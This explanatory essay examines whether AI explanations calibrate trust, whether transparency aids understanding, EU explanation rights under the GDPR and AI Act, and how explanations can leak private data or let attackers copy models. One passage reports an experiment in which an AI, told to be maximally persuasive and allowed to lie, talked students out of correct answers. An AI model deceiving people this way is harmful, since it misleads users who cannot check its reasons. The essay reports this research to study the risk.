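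Students who saw the correct answers learned to discount a bad adviser, though not completely. Those who did not see them followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as readily as one that had been right, and the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. In the experiment in the second row, students without feedback rated the wrong adviser as making more errors, at 4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale. They seem to have had some sense that it was unreliable, but they still followed it.

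Jones and colleagues also compared conversations, which included reasons and rhetoric, with a hint that only stated an answer. When students had confidently got a question right, the hint led them to switch to a false answer 17 per cent of the time, and a conversation did so 42 per cent of the time. This test was harsher than most software would pose, because the researchers had told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. It still shows that hearing an adviser's reasons gives people little protection when they cannot judge those reasons independently.

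Trust also did not become better calibrated with experience in a medical study where participants never learned which of an AI's assessments were correct. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK evaluate the AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions, each shown with a heat map and a score for how reliable the assessment was. Different groups received different introductions to the system. The only introduction that reliably affected calibration showed that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the AI's assessment of the same lesion.

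Feedback does not fully solve the problem. Participants in Marusich and colleagues' experiment saw the correct answer after every decision, and explanations still seemed to make them follow more wrong predictions. The AI was right about 70 per cent of the time, so most of the feedback would have confirmed its predictions. Four consecutive failures are a much clearer warning than an occasional one. Loan officers are in a worse position than either group, because a borrower may take years to default.

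### Trust that comes from elsewhere

People's trust also depends on things that have little to do with how well a system performs. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish health professionals to rate their trust in AI systems described in 16 short scenarios. A familiar interface, agreement among colleagues and explainability all had large effects on trust, with coefficients of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.63, compared with 0.10 for the system's stated accuracy.

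On these figures, a hospital could gain far more trust by adding explanations to a mediocre system than by making the system more accurate, although the coefficients depend partly on how widely the scenarios varied each feature. The professionals were also rating imaginary systems, and may have been sceptical of accuracy figures supplied by others. Colleagues' agreement is good evidence about a system only if they have tested it, not if each of them trusts it because the others do.

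The same cue can work well when it carries independent information. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams with AI partners. On the questions they answered together, the players first gave their own answer, then saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AI systems before choosing a final answer. When they revised an answer, agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8 per cent of decisions and explanations for 4.4 per cent. The teams raised their accuracy from 42.8 per cent to 81.7 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent for an AI partner picked at random. But when one AI agreed with the players' wrong answer, they became much more likely to reject the correct answer from the other.

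### When explanations help

An explanation is most likely to improve reliance when checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Suppose a loan officer's software is wrong in 20% of cases, and each mistake she misses adds 30 minutes of work. A check that caught every mistake would save her an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes per case, so it would be worth doing if it took two minutes. If she could only check by reassessing the whole file, which takes 20 minutes, she would save time by following the software and accepting the mistakes, so over-reliance can be sensible when explanations are tedious to check.

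Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes in 2023. Tracing a suggested path through a large maze is much quicker than finding one, so participants could easily see when the AI had gone wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI when the mazes were hard, but made no clear difference when they were easy and checking saved little effort. The same year, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued more generally that explanations rarely help people and AI perform better together because they rarely let people verify the AI's answer.

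This may help explain the results of Cohen and colleagues. A written explanation of an LSAT question sets out an argument in the same form as the question, so a student can look for the step that doesn't follow. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the student has to turn the words back into shapes and positions, which may be as hard as solving the puzzle. Cohen and colleagues suggest this difference as one of several possible causes.

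Good explanations can also help people notice errors by pointing to evidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large 2025 experiment in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. But people relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations linked a chatbot's claims about a dataset to the analysis behind them. With these citations, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate, though they were not making decisions with something at stake.

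Gor and colleagues found something similar among the quiz players, who were 12 per cent more likely to abandon a wrong answer when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. In one match, one AI agreed with the players' guess with 95 per cent confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80 per cent confidence. The players correctly preferred the second answer because its explanation cited the wording of the question. The study was observational, though, so the AIs that cited clues may also have been better in other ways, or the questions may have been easier.

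Gor and colleagues found that the presence of quotations was a good predictor of which explanations the players chose, but not one of the best predictors of whether the AI was right. Quotations are easy to add for style, so they help only if the reader compares them with the question and checks whether they support the answer.

An explanation lets the loan officer confirm the formula's arithmetic in seconds and perhaps notice a wrong figure in the file, but neither check shows whether the applicant would repay. The path that explains the answer to a maze also proves it, but a prediction about the next five years cannot be proved this way. Even a perfectly faithful account of how the software made the prediction may not help her judge whether it is right.

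### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement would disappear if every experiment reported separately how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice. If explanations make trust better placed, people who receive them should follow wrong advice less often and right advice at least as often. If people follow both more often, the explanations have persuaded them, and if they follow both less often, they have become more sceptical in general. In either case, they may be no better at telling right advice from wrong.

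Researchers would also have to vary the explanation and the system's reliability independently. The most informative comparison is with people who see only the AI's answer, because much of the benefit comes from the answer. It is also useful to include people working without the AI, to see whether they have anything to add. By recording how long people spend checking, researchers could test whether the effort of checking explains why some explanations help and others don't.

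These experiments need to be much larger than most have been. Suppose explanations reduced how often people follow wrong advice from 75 to 70 per cent. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 1,250 decisions on wrong advice in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, even if every decision were independent, whereas Cohen and colleagues had 80 such decisions. An accurate AI makes this harder because it gives people few mistakes to catch. Researchers can add mistakes, but people may behave differently when an AI fails more often than it would in use.

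Benk and Sokol doubt that such experiments can cover every important decision. Testing whether trust is well placed requires a known right answer, and they argue that many real decisions lack one. They imagine a hiker who follows an AI's correct advice about which path is shorter, finds no shelter there when a storm breaks, and slips on the wet ground. Her trust was well calibrated about the path's length, but length was the wrong thing to ask about. Similarly, someone choosing a medical treatment may not have decided how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one, and the advice may change how she weighs them.

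Loan decisions have a right answer in the narrow sense that people either repay or don't, but a bank never learns whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. To find out whether explanations help its officers catch mistaken refusals, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its software rejects and accept the losses on those who don't repay.

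## Does transparency produce understanding?

People may not understand a system even when they can see its code, so a bank that publishes its software may not enable them to judge it for themselves. In 2023 Twitter published much of the code that chose which posts its users saw. It kept back the trained models and the data they had learned from, so even an engineer who read every published line could not have predicted what would appear in a particular person's feed. People can also understand a decision without seeing the system behind it. A lender, for example, can give an applicant a clear and accurate counterfactual explanation without revealing its model.

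### What there is to see

Researchers who call a model transparent may mean that a person can grasp the whole model, that each of its parts makes sense, or that they know how its training procedure behaves. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separated these three senses, and researchers still use them to sort models, as in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

A model is *simulatable* if someone can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. The bank's formula, which subtracts debt from half of income, is easily simulatable. Lipton argues that simulatability depends more on a model's size than its type, so a linear formula with thousands of inputs may be less transparent than a small neural network. A single decision can also be easier to follow than the whole model. A decision tree with 1,024 possible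 endpoints may need only ten yes-or-no questions for each applicant, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. An applicant could trace the path to her own refusal in a minute without learning how the bank treats anyone else.

A model is *decomposable* if each input, number and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the bank's formula, the 0.5 means that an extra 1,000 euros of income makes up for 500 euros of debt. But Lipton warns that such readings are fragile, because a number's meaning depends on what else is in the model, and he gives the link between flu and vaccination as an example. Suppose that 1,000 people are vaccinated and 1,000 are not, and that 800 of the vaccinated people are old but only 200 of the unvaccinated. The vaccine halves everyone's risk of flu, from 20 to 10 per cent for the old and from 4 to 2 per cent for the young. Then 80 + 4 = 84 vaccinated people catch flu, compared with 40 +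 32 = 72 unvaccinated people. A model that leaves out age will make the vaccine look harmful, so people who read its numbers will find them clear but will be misled about the vaccine.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Researchers can prove that training a linear model leads to a single best solution, but Lipton noted that they had no such guarantee for neural networks. Such a guarantee matters to a bank that retrains its software every month and wants to be sure that retraining won't cause strange behavior, but it is of little use to an applicant.

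Lipton separates explanations produced after the fact from transparency, and observes that people explain themselves all the time despite having none of the three kinds he describes. The first kind, simulatability, refers to what a person can do, so a simulatable model is by definition one that somebody can understand.

### Seeing a system and knowing it

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that calls for transparency assume that observing a system gives people insight, and that this insight gives them the knowledge they need to control it. They describe ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. For example, an organisation can bury the important facts by answering a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Exposure may change nothing if the people responsible are powerful enough to ignore it. Openness also puts the work of finding and interpreting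 information on individuals, who may lack the time or training.

Being able to see a system does not guarantee understanding it. When Google's photo software labelled black people as gorillas, the engineers had complete access to the system and still could not say precisely where the problem was. Published code also shows a system at only one moment, and a system that keeps learning may soon behave differently.

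Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system instead of inside it, at the people and institutions around the code. For the loan software, this would mean asking who chose the threshold of 10, whether loan officers ever overrule a refusal, and what happens to complaints. This is good advice, but it broadens the study so much that someone has to set its limits.

Most of the limitations Ananny and Crawford describe show that transparency is not enough, and many of its defenders would agree. They also accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. Their more distinctive claim is that people learn about complex systems by interacting with them, and that looking inside is a poor substitute. Experiments can test at least part of this claim by measuring what people learn from looking inside.

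### Showing people the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people predicted the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Participants who had this help all saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. The model used either two features (floor area and the number of bathrooms) or eight, and participants saw either the weight it gave to each feature or a black box.

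In the first experiment, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict. Those who saw the weights of the eight-feature model were the worst, behind even participants who saw no weights. Transparency therefore helped people understand a very small model but seems to have hindered their understanding of a slightly larger one, which was still tiny by the standards of machine learning.

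Participants shown the transparent two-feature model understood it better than others understood the eight-feature black box, but they did not follow its predictions more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were.

The most surprising result came from a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the researchers had invented to make the model fail. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. The weights showed the cause of the error, since the three bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. Yet participants who saw the weights corrected the prediction less than participants who saw a black box. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

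Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note that pointed out unusual apartments, and for them the harm from transparency almost disappeared. This suggests that if a bank shows its loan officers the formula, it could reduce the harm simply by flagging unusual applications.

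The participants were members of the public who received a flat fee, so they lost nothing by being wrong. A loan officer who has to answer for her mistakes might check the model more carefully. Still, the experiments show that predicting a model's output is different from recognizing when it is wrong. People who saw the two-feature display would have scored well on Páez's test of understanding, which asks what-if questions about a system, so the test would not have revealed their difficulty in spotting the model's errors.

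### Disclosure after bad news

In *How Much Information?* (2016), Kizilcec studied people with more at stake: 103 learners in an online course whose classmates graded their essays. Software adjusted the grades to correct for classmates who marked too harshly or generously. One group of learners saw only their final grade. A second group also read an explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the explanation together with the original grades and how the software had changed them. All the learners then answered questions that Kizilcec combined into a trust score from 0 to 6.

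| What learners saw | Trust after a lower grade than expected | Trust after a grade close to expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Grade and explanation of the procedure | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed learners, the explanation raised trust and the additional data lowered it again. Kizilcec suggests that the data confused people or drew their attention back to a result that seemed unfair. A less worrying possibility is that the data gave some learners a good reason to trust the software less, by showing them that it had reduced the high marks their classmates gave them.

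The explanation probably did not work by making the algorithm clear. It told learners that the software used "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few of them could have followed. It also told them that the software corrected for biased graders, which may have been enough to reassure them. Kizilcec measured understanding only by asking learners how well they understood the grading, and included their answers in the trust score, so the figures in the table combine understanding with trust. He reports that learners felt they understood more when they saw only the explanation than when they also saw the original grades. The six groups averaged about 17 learners, so the exact figures are uncertain.

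ResponseSource's press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026) describes a more recent and much larger study at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. In the study, 859 UK adults imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked in general, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 with the general explanation and 4.33 with the specific one.

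The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust. People who put accountability first should find it worrying, because they want explanations to help people contest decisions, and an appeal is how a person gets a wrong decision corrected. Whether fewer appeals are good or bad depends on which ones disappear. Suppose that 100 people lose their cases and that 20 of these decisions are wrong:

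| | Wrong decisions appealed (of 20) | Correct decisions appealed (of 80) | All appeals | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 48 | 60 | 20 per cent |
| Explanation that reassures everyone | 9 | 36 | 45 | 20 per cent |
| Explanation that informs people | 12 | 33 | 45 | 27 per cent |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a quarter. The reassuring one leads three more people to leave wrong decisions unchallenged, while the informative one prevents only appeals that should have failed. The press release gives average intentions for everyone, which could result from either explanation.

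Two of its results, though, suggest that the explanations reassured participants. The general explanation reduced the intention to appeal nearly as much as the specific one, despite telling participants nothing about their own cases. Feeling respected was also the strongest reason why explanations raised trust, accounting for 61 to 72 per cent of the relationship. A court can treat people with respect, as it should, and still make the wrong decision. However, appeals take time and money, and learning that a process is generally reliable can be a sensible reason not to appeal. The participants were also only imagining a case, and someone who has actually lost custody of a child may be harder to persuade.

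Comparing real explanations with empty ones can help show whether trust depends on what an explanation says. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019) describes a small study in which people used a prototype app with no explanation, a real explanation, or an empty one. The empty explanation used words like "because" but added nothing to what people already knew about the algorithm. It produced about as much trust as the real one. If people responded to court decisions in the same way, empty explanations could reduce appeals without helping anyone understand the decisions.

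### What European law requires

European law distinguishes publishing a formula from explaining a decision. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if it has legal effects or affects her in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises or that have her explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or her consent, it must still let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets her demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

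Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introduction. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation.

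The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The agency told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good. It refused to say more, saying its method was a trade secret.

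The Court ruled that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system did not excuse the agency from explaining. The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

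This standard draws on both main views of explainability. "Actually applied" requires the explanation to be faithful, and whether an explanation is intelligible depends on the person who receives it. Under this ruling, the bank could probably satisfy the law by telling the refused applicant which of her data it used and that it would have approved her with a debt of 10, but she would still not know that the formula counts only half of her income.

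She might also have no way to check that the explanation was true. In CK's case, what the agency told her did not match its assessment. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna had proposed giving CK the formula, the value it gave to each fact about her and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. She would also receive the scores that the same rule had produced for other people in the six months before and after her own. She or someone she hired could then have tested the agency's account.

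But those scores may reveal other people's data, and the formula may be a trade secret. The Court gave neither interest automatic priority. An organisation that thinks an explanation would reveal protected information must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access when a trade secret was at stake. So a person may receive an explanation that she cannot verify herself, but that an official with the time and expertise can.

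Both GDPR rights apply only to decisions made by machines alone, so a bank could avoid them by having an officer approve every refusal. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court partly closed this gap by ruling that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further by letting people ask for an explanation even if a human made the final decision, as agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out. This right, set out in Article 86, covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. It applies when a decision significantly affects someone and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements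 of the decision. Someone refused a loan could therefore ask whether the loan officer did more than accept the software's answer.

This right, set out in Article 86, seems to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date from which most of the Act's rules were due to apply. An amendment that came into force a few days earlier postponed some of those rules. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendment, reports that the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit scoring moved to 2 December 2027, and does not list Article 86 among the changes. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a summary by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the postponed requirements are those in the first three sections of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) adds that the general starting date did not change.

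The right may be hard to use before the end of 2027. The postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its software does not officially count as high-risk yet. They also include developers' duties to document their systems and tell buyers how to interpret the results, so a bank may have to explain software to applicants before its supplier is required to provide that information.

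### What companies disclose

Notices that companies already provide illustrate how such duties can go wrong. In 2018 Athanasios Andreou and colleagues tested the notices that Facebook showed to users who asked why they were seeing an advertisement. The researchers bought advertisements aimed at volunteers, so they could compare each notice with the targeting they had chosen. Besides basic facts such as age and location, the notices gave at most one of the characteristics that the advertiser had selected, and this tended to be the one that the most users shared. An advertiser who wanted to reach people with a rare illness could have hidden this by also selecting something that nearly everyone shares, such as using a mobile phone, which the notice would then have mentioned instead.

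Such a notice is true, short and easy to understand, but it leaves out the one thing the user would want to know. People also leave out causes when they explain things to each other, but they usually try to select the one that matters to the listener. Facebook has since expanded its notices, but more recent work has found similar problems on other platforms. In 2024 Sepehr Mousavi and colleagues examined the reasons TikTok gave for recommending videos and found that many were generic and some were wrong. For example, automated accounts that had never commented on anything could be told that they had commented on similar videos.

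Both audits worked because the researchers controlled one side of the process and so knew what a correct explanation would be. An ordinary user, who sees only the notice, cannot tell whether its explanation is complete and has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

Disclosure about whole systems is uneven as well. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the developers of large AI models on 100 indicators, such as whether they reveal where their training data came from. In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, though part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators and in the companies included. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The index measures transparency in the narrow sense of whether a company has released information, so a company could score 100 even if nobody understood what it published.

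Specialists may be able to use information that would mean nothing to the public. *Transparent to whom* argues that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience, meaning people able and willing to question what they see. In late 2026 two leading AI companies began to give such people access. Anthropic announced in October that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to its employees'. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The assessors publish their own findings, but both companies can require them to remove some information, and OpenAI can also ask them to delay publication.

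Under this arrangement, METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It separately criticised one of the company's risk reports for understating the acceleration. The public could hardly have learned this from the company's own documents. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up. Readers therefore cannot check most of the reasons for METR's conclusion and have to decide how far to trust METR. The Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets similarly lets an expert or official see what the public does not, although a court, unlike METR, can order a company to reveal more.

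### How to tell whether a disclosure has informed anyone

Researchers often ask people whether they feel informed. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), for example, studied whether people thought they had received adequate information about an automated decision. Feeling informed is a poor measure of what people have learned, because people readily overrate their understanding, though organisations have reasons to care about it. There is even less evidence about the people affected by real decisions. Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on individuals whose cases had gone through an AI-assisted process. Evaluations looked at the people who operated the systems and often relied on their own reports of time saved.

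Better evidence would come from testing whether a disclosure lets people do something they could not do before. The bank could randomly divide refused applicants into three groups. The first would receive only the decision, the second a notice as long as the explanation but with no real content, and the third the explanation itself. Some of their files would contain mistakes, such as a debt the applicant had already paid off. If the explanation informs people, applicants in the third group should find these mistakes more often than those in the other two. They should also appeal more often when a mistake changed the decision, and the extra appeals should tend to succeed.

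The bank would also have to check a random sample of the decisions that nobody appealed. Otherwise, a notice that discouraged all but the most obvious complaints would look very successful, because nearly all the remaining appeals would be justified.

Researchers could test technical disclosures in a similar way, but with auditors as participants. They could let all the auditors use a system, give only some of them its documentation, and count how many known faults each group finds. A third group with the documentation but no access to the system would test Ananny and Crawford's claim that people learn more by interacting with a system than by looking inside it.

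None of this would require the bank to lend money to people it expects to default. It can find out whether a debt in an applicant's file is correct by checking her bank statements, which takes days instead of years.

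## Does explaining cost privacy or serve it?

A loan applicant can object to an incorrect debt in her file only if she knows that the bank has the figure and used it. Explaining the decision therefore serves her privacy, which includes having a say in how others use information about her. But the bank's software was trained on the records of earlier borrowers, so an explanation can reveal things about them. It can also reveal things about the applicant if someone else reads it.

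### Explaining how an organisation uses data

*Privacy Explanations* (Brunotte, Specht and colleagues, 2022) examines explanations of why a program needs particular data. In the survey, 91.6 per cent of respondents were generally interested in receiving them, and the researchers concluded that such explanations could increase trust and make people more aware of their privacy. However, people who express interest in a survey may not read the explanations once they have them.

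*Interpretable Machine Learning for Privacy-Preserving Pervasive Systems* (2017) proposed explaining what a program can infer from personal data, which people often cannot guess. A bank customer might share her card payments without realising that they could show she is pregnant.

How much people learn from an explanation depends on how it presents the information. *You do understand that people don't trust technology?* (2026) reports two surveys, with 966 participants, about hardware that protects data while a computer is using it. Participants generally answered correctly when the explanation stated the answer, but struggled when they had to infer it. *Models Matter* (2024) tested explanations of differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change what an organisation releases. Labels that showed where the information would go improved comprehension,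 while text-only explanations did no better than an earlier explanation. Some readers distrusted explanations that described the protection without saying how it worked.

An explanation can reassure people about their privacy without protecting it. In a survey of 1,314 voice-assistant users, Seymour and Such (2022), in *Ignorance is Bliss?*, found that privacy explanations relieved privacy concerns, whereas explanations about trust made concerns about trust worse. *Digital Contact Tracing* (2025), a small study, found no relationship between understanding how an app protected privacy and being willing to trust it. In the experiment in *Impacts of Contextualized Communication of Privacy*, an online bookshop explained its privacy practices, and the benefits of sharing data, at the point where it asked for the data. Customers became more willing to share their data and bought considerably more.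 They may have made a better-informed choice, but the extra data and sales would give the shop a reason to explain even if they hadn't.

In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum doubts that better explanations can fix a system that relies on consent. She argues that clearer privacy policies still assume that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. She wants rules about what websites may collect and whom they may share it with.

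These rules would follow from her theory of contextual integrity, which Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, introduced to explain what is wrong with watching people in public. It holds that information should move in ways that fit the norms of the setting. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five features, which for the loan might look like this:

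| | Applying for the loan | Explaining the refusal | Citing another customer's default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Applicant | Bank | Bank |
| Recipient | Bank | Applicant | Applicant |
| Subject | Applicant | Applicant | Other customer |
| Type of information | Income and debts | How these affected the decision | Repayment history |
| Terms | Only for assessing the loan | So that she can contest it | Without the customer's agreement |

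The explanation in the middle column does not reduce the applicant's privacy, even though information moves. Nissenbaum complains that people who talk of trading privacy for something useful usually assume that privacy means stopping all flow of information. In her view, the bank violates privacy only when a flow breaks the norms, as the one in the last column probably does.

*The danger of contextual integrity*, a critique, acknowledges that contextual integrity has become perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science. The theory identifies the right questions but does not supply the norms, and few settled customs exist for explanations of software. People also have to notice that information is being shared before they can ask whether it should be. For example, a bank could easily send an explanation without realising that it contained someone's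 income.

### What the loan explanations give away

Suppose that a stranger opens the refused applicant's letter. It says that her income and her debt each lowered her score by 5 compared with the average applicant, but gives neither figure. If the stranger knows the formula and the averages, he can work them out:

−5 = 0.5 × (income − 50), so income = 40

−5 = −(debt − 10), so debt = 15

This is an example of reconstruction, in which an attacker recovers private information about a person from an explanation. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, including work by Toma and Kikuchi that proves a general version of this result for linear models and exact Shapley values. Shapley values are a widely used kind of feature attribution, and the letter's attributions are exact Shapley values.

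An attacker may not need to know the formula. In another study in the review, Luo and colleagues submitted their own data to a service to learn how inputs related to explanations, then used this relationship to estimate other people's data from their explanations. The attack worked on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, and recovered the features that mattered most to the model more reliably than others. Duddu and Boutet inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations, even when the model had never received those attributes, because other features were correlated with them.

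The same arithmetic can reveal the model instead of the person. The applicant knows her own income, so she can divide the attribution by her distance from the average, −5 ÷ (40 − 50), and learn that the weight on income is 0.5. Counterfactual explanations are at least as revealing. If she knows that the rule is linear and that her two counterfactuals (an income of 50 with a debt of 15, and an income of 40 with a debt of 10) only just qualify, she can draw a straight line through them:

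highest debt allowed = 0.5 × income − 10

She can now predict the bank's decision for anybody. Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, therefore also helps people copy the model. Oksuz and colleagues describe a study in which Aïvodji and colleagues trained a copy that agreed with the original about 93 per cent of the time after 1,000 queries. More varied counterfactuals made copying easier.

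Copying a model breaches its owner's secrecy more than anyone's privacy, but an attacker who has a copy can experiment on it unobserved to prepare an attack on people's data.

### One gradient for a linear model

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studied explanations based on gradients, which measure how quickly the output would change with each input. For the loan, the gradient is 0.5 for income and −1 for debt for every applicant. A single gradient therefore reveals every weight in a linear model, however many inputs it has. A copier would still need the bank's threshold of 10, but could get it from one borderline case.

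Neural networks take more work. Milli and colleagues analysed networks with one hidden layer, which divide the possible inputs into regions and are linear within each, so the gradient changes only at the borders. Their algorithm searches a random line through the inputs for these changes, halving the interval at each step. The change at a border gives the weights of one hidden unit, apart from a plus or minus sign that a later step recovers. Under certain assumptions about the weights, the number of queries depends on the number of hidden units and not on the number of inputs.

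Seeing gradients can greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a model. A network with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has 100,100 weights. Each prediction reveals one number, so a copier would need roughly 100,000 predictions, whereas each gradient reveals 1,000 numbers, so about 100 gradients could contain enough information. The algorithm needs only modestly more than that minimum. In a test on handwritten digits with a different kind of network, a copy reached 95 per cent accuracy with 10 gradients, compared with 1,000 queries when the copier saw only the predicted labels.

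### Finding out whose records a model learned from

Membership inference means working out whether a particular person's record was in a model's training data. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had asked for help with their debts, learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal the sensitive fact that they had asked for help.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, 2019) tested whether explanations make it easier for an attacker to tell if a record was in the training data. Training tends to push a model's decision boundary, where its output switches from one answer to another, away from the training records. Small changes to one of those records therefore have little effect on the output, which means the gradients there tend to be small. The attacker guesses that a record was in the training data if the variance of its attributions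 is below a threshold.

Half the records in each test were in the training data, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Attacks using gradients did better than guessing on shopping records and Texas hospital stays. They failed on two sets of photographs, where gradients varied too much from one image to another, and on census and diabetes data, where the models had hardly memorised anything. The census model was 85 per cent accurate on both its training data and new data, whereas the Texas model was 98 per cent accurate on its training data and 52 per cent on new data.

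Shokri and colleagues also tested SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many slightly altered copies of an input, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs. Attacks using these explanations did no better than guessing. However, they suspected that the explanations were also less faithful to the model, because the altered inputs are often unlike any real data and the explanations may describe how the model behaves on cases that never occur. They argued that if a model has memorised people's records, a good explanation should reflect that.

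Explanations that show real training records are much riskier. Shokri and colleagues examined a method that explains an output by showing the training records that influenced it most. A training record often influences the model's output for that same record, so someone who submits a neighbour's details may get the neighbour's record back, which proves it was in the data. With repeated queries, the researchers could recover almost all of some datasets. Unusual records tend to have more influence, so members of minorities faced a higher risk of exposure.

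### How much an explanation adds

A successful attack that uses an explanation does not show that the explanation was responsible. Oksuz and colleagues therefore define the leakage that it adds as a difference:

added leakage = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

M is the success of attack A. In both cases the attacker has the model's output o, other knowledge K and a fixed number of queries Q, but has the explanation e only in the first. If the stranger already knows the formula, the refusal and the applicant's debt of 15, he can work out that her income is below 50, because with 50 she would have scored 10. With the attribution, he can work out that it is exactly 40. A loan officer who has her file learns nothing new about her from the same letter.

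Few studies cleanly compare attacks with and without explanations. In a study by Ezzeddine and colleagues, cited by Oksuz and colleagues, counterfactuals raised the accuracy of membership inference on recordings of brain activity from 58 to 77 per cent. Liu and colleagues reported much stronger attacks on images, but a version without explanations also beat older attacks by a wide margin, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement. When Shokri and colleagues gave the attacker the size of the model's error on each record, they found no evidence that explanations added anything.

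The review also separates five routes by which an attacker can get an explanation. The middle column applies them to the loan:

| Route | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The service provides it | Someone submits many loan applications and collects the explanations | Less detail and limits on queries |
| The attacker constructs it | Someone works out an explanation from approvals and refusals | Protecting the decisions as well |
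| It was meant for someone else | A stranger reads the applicant's letter | Secure storage and early deletion |
| The attacker has inside access | An employee measures how past borrowers affected the model | Restricting and auditing access |
| The owner published it | The bank releases a simplified version of its model | Testing before publication |

A bank that stops explaining its decisions does not remove every risk, because outsiders can still construct their own explanations. Limiting how many queries people can make does little good when two counterfactuals are enough to copy the bank's decision rule.

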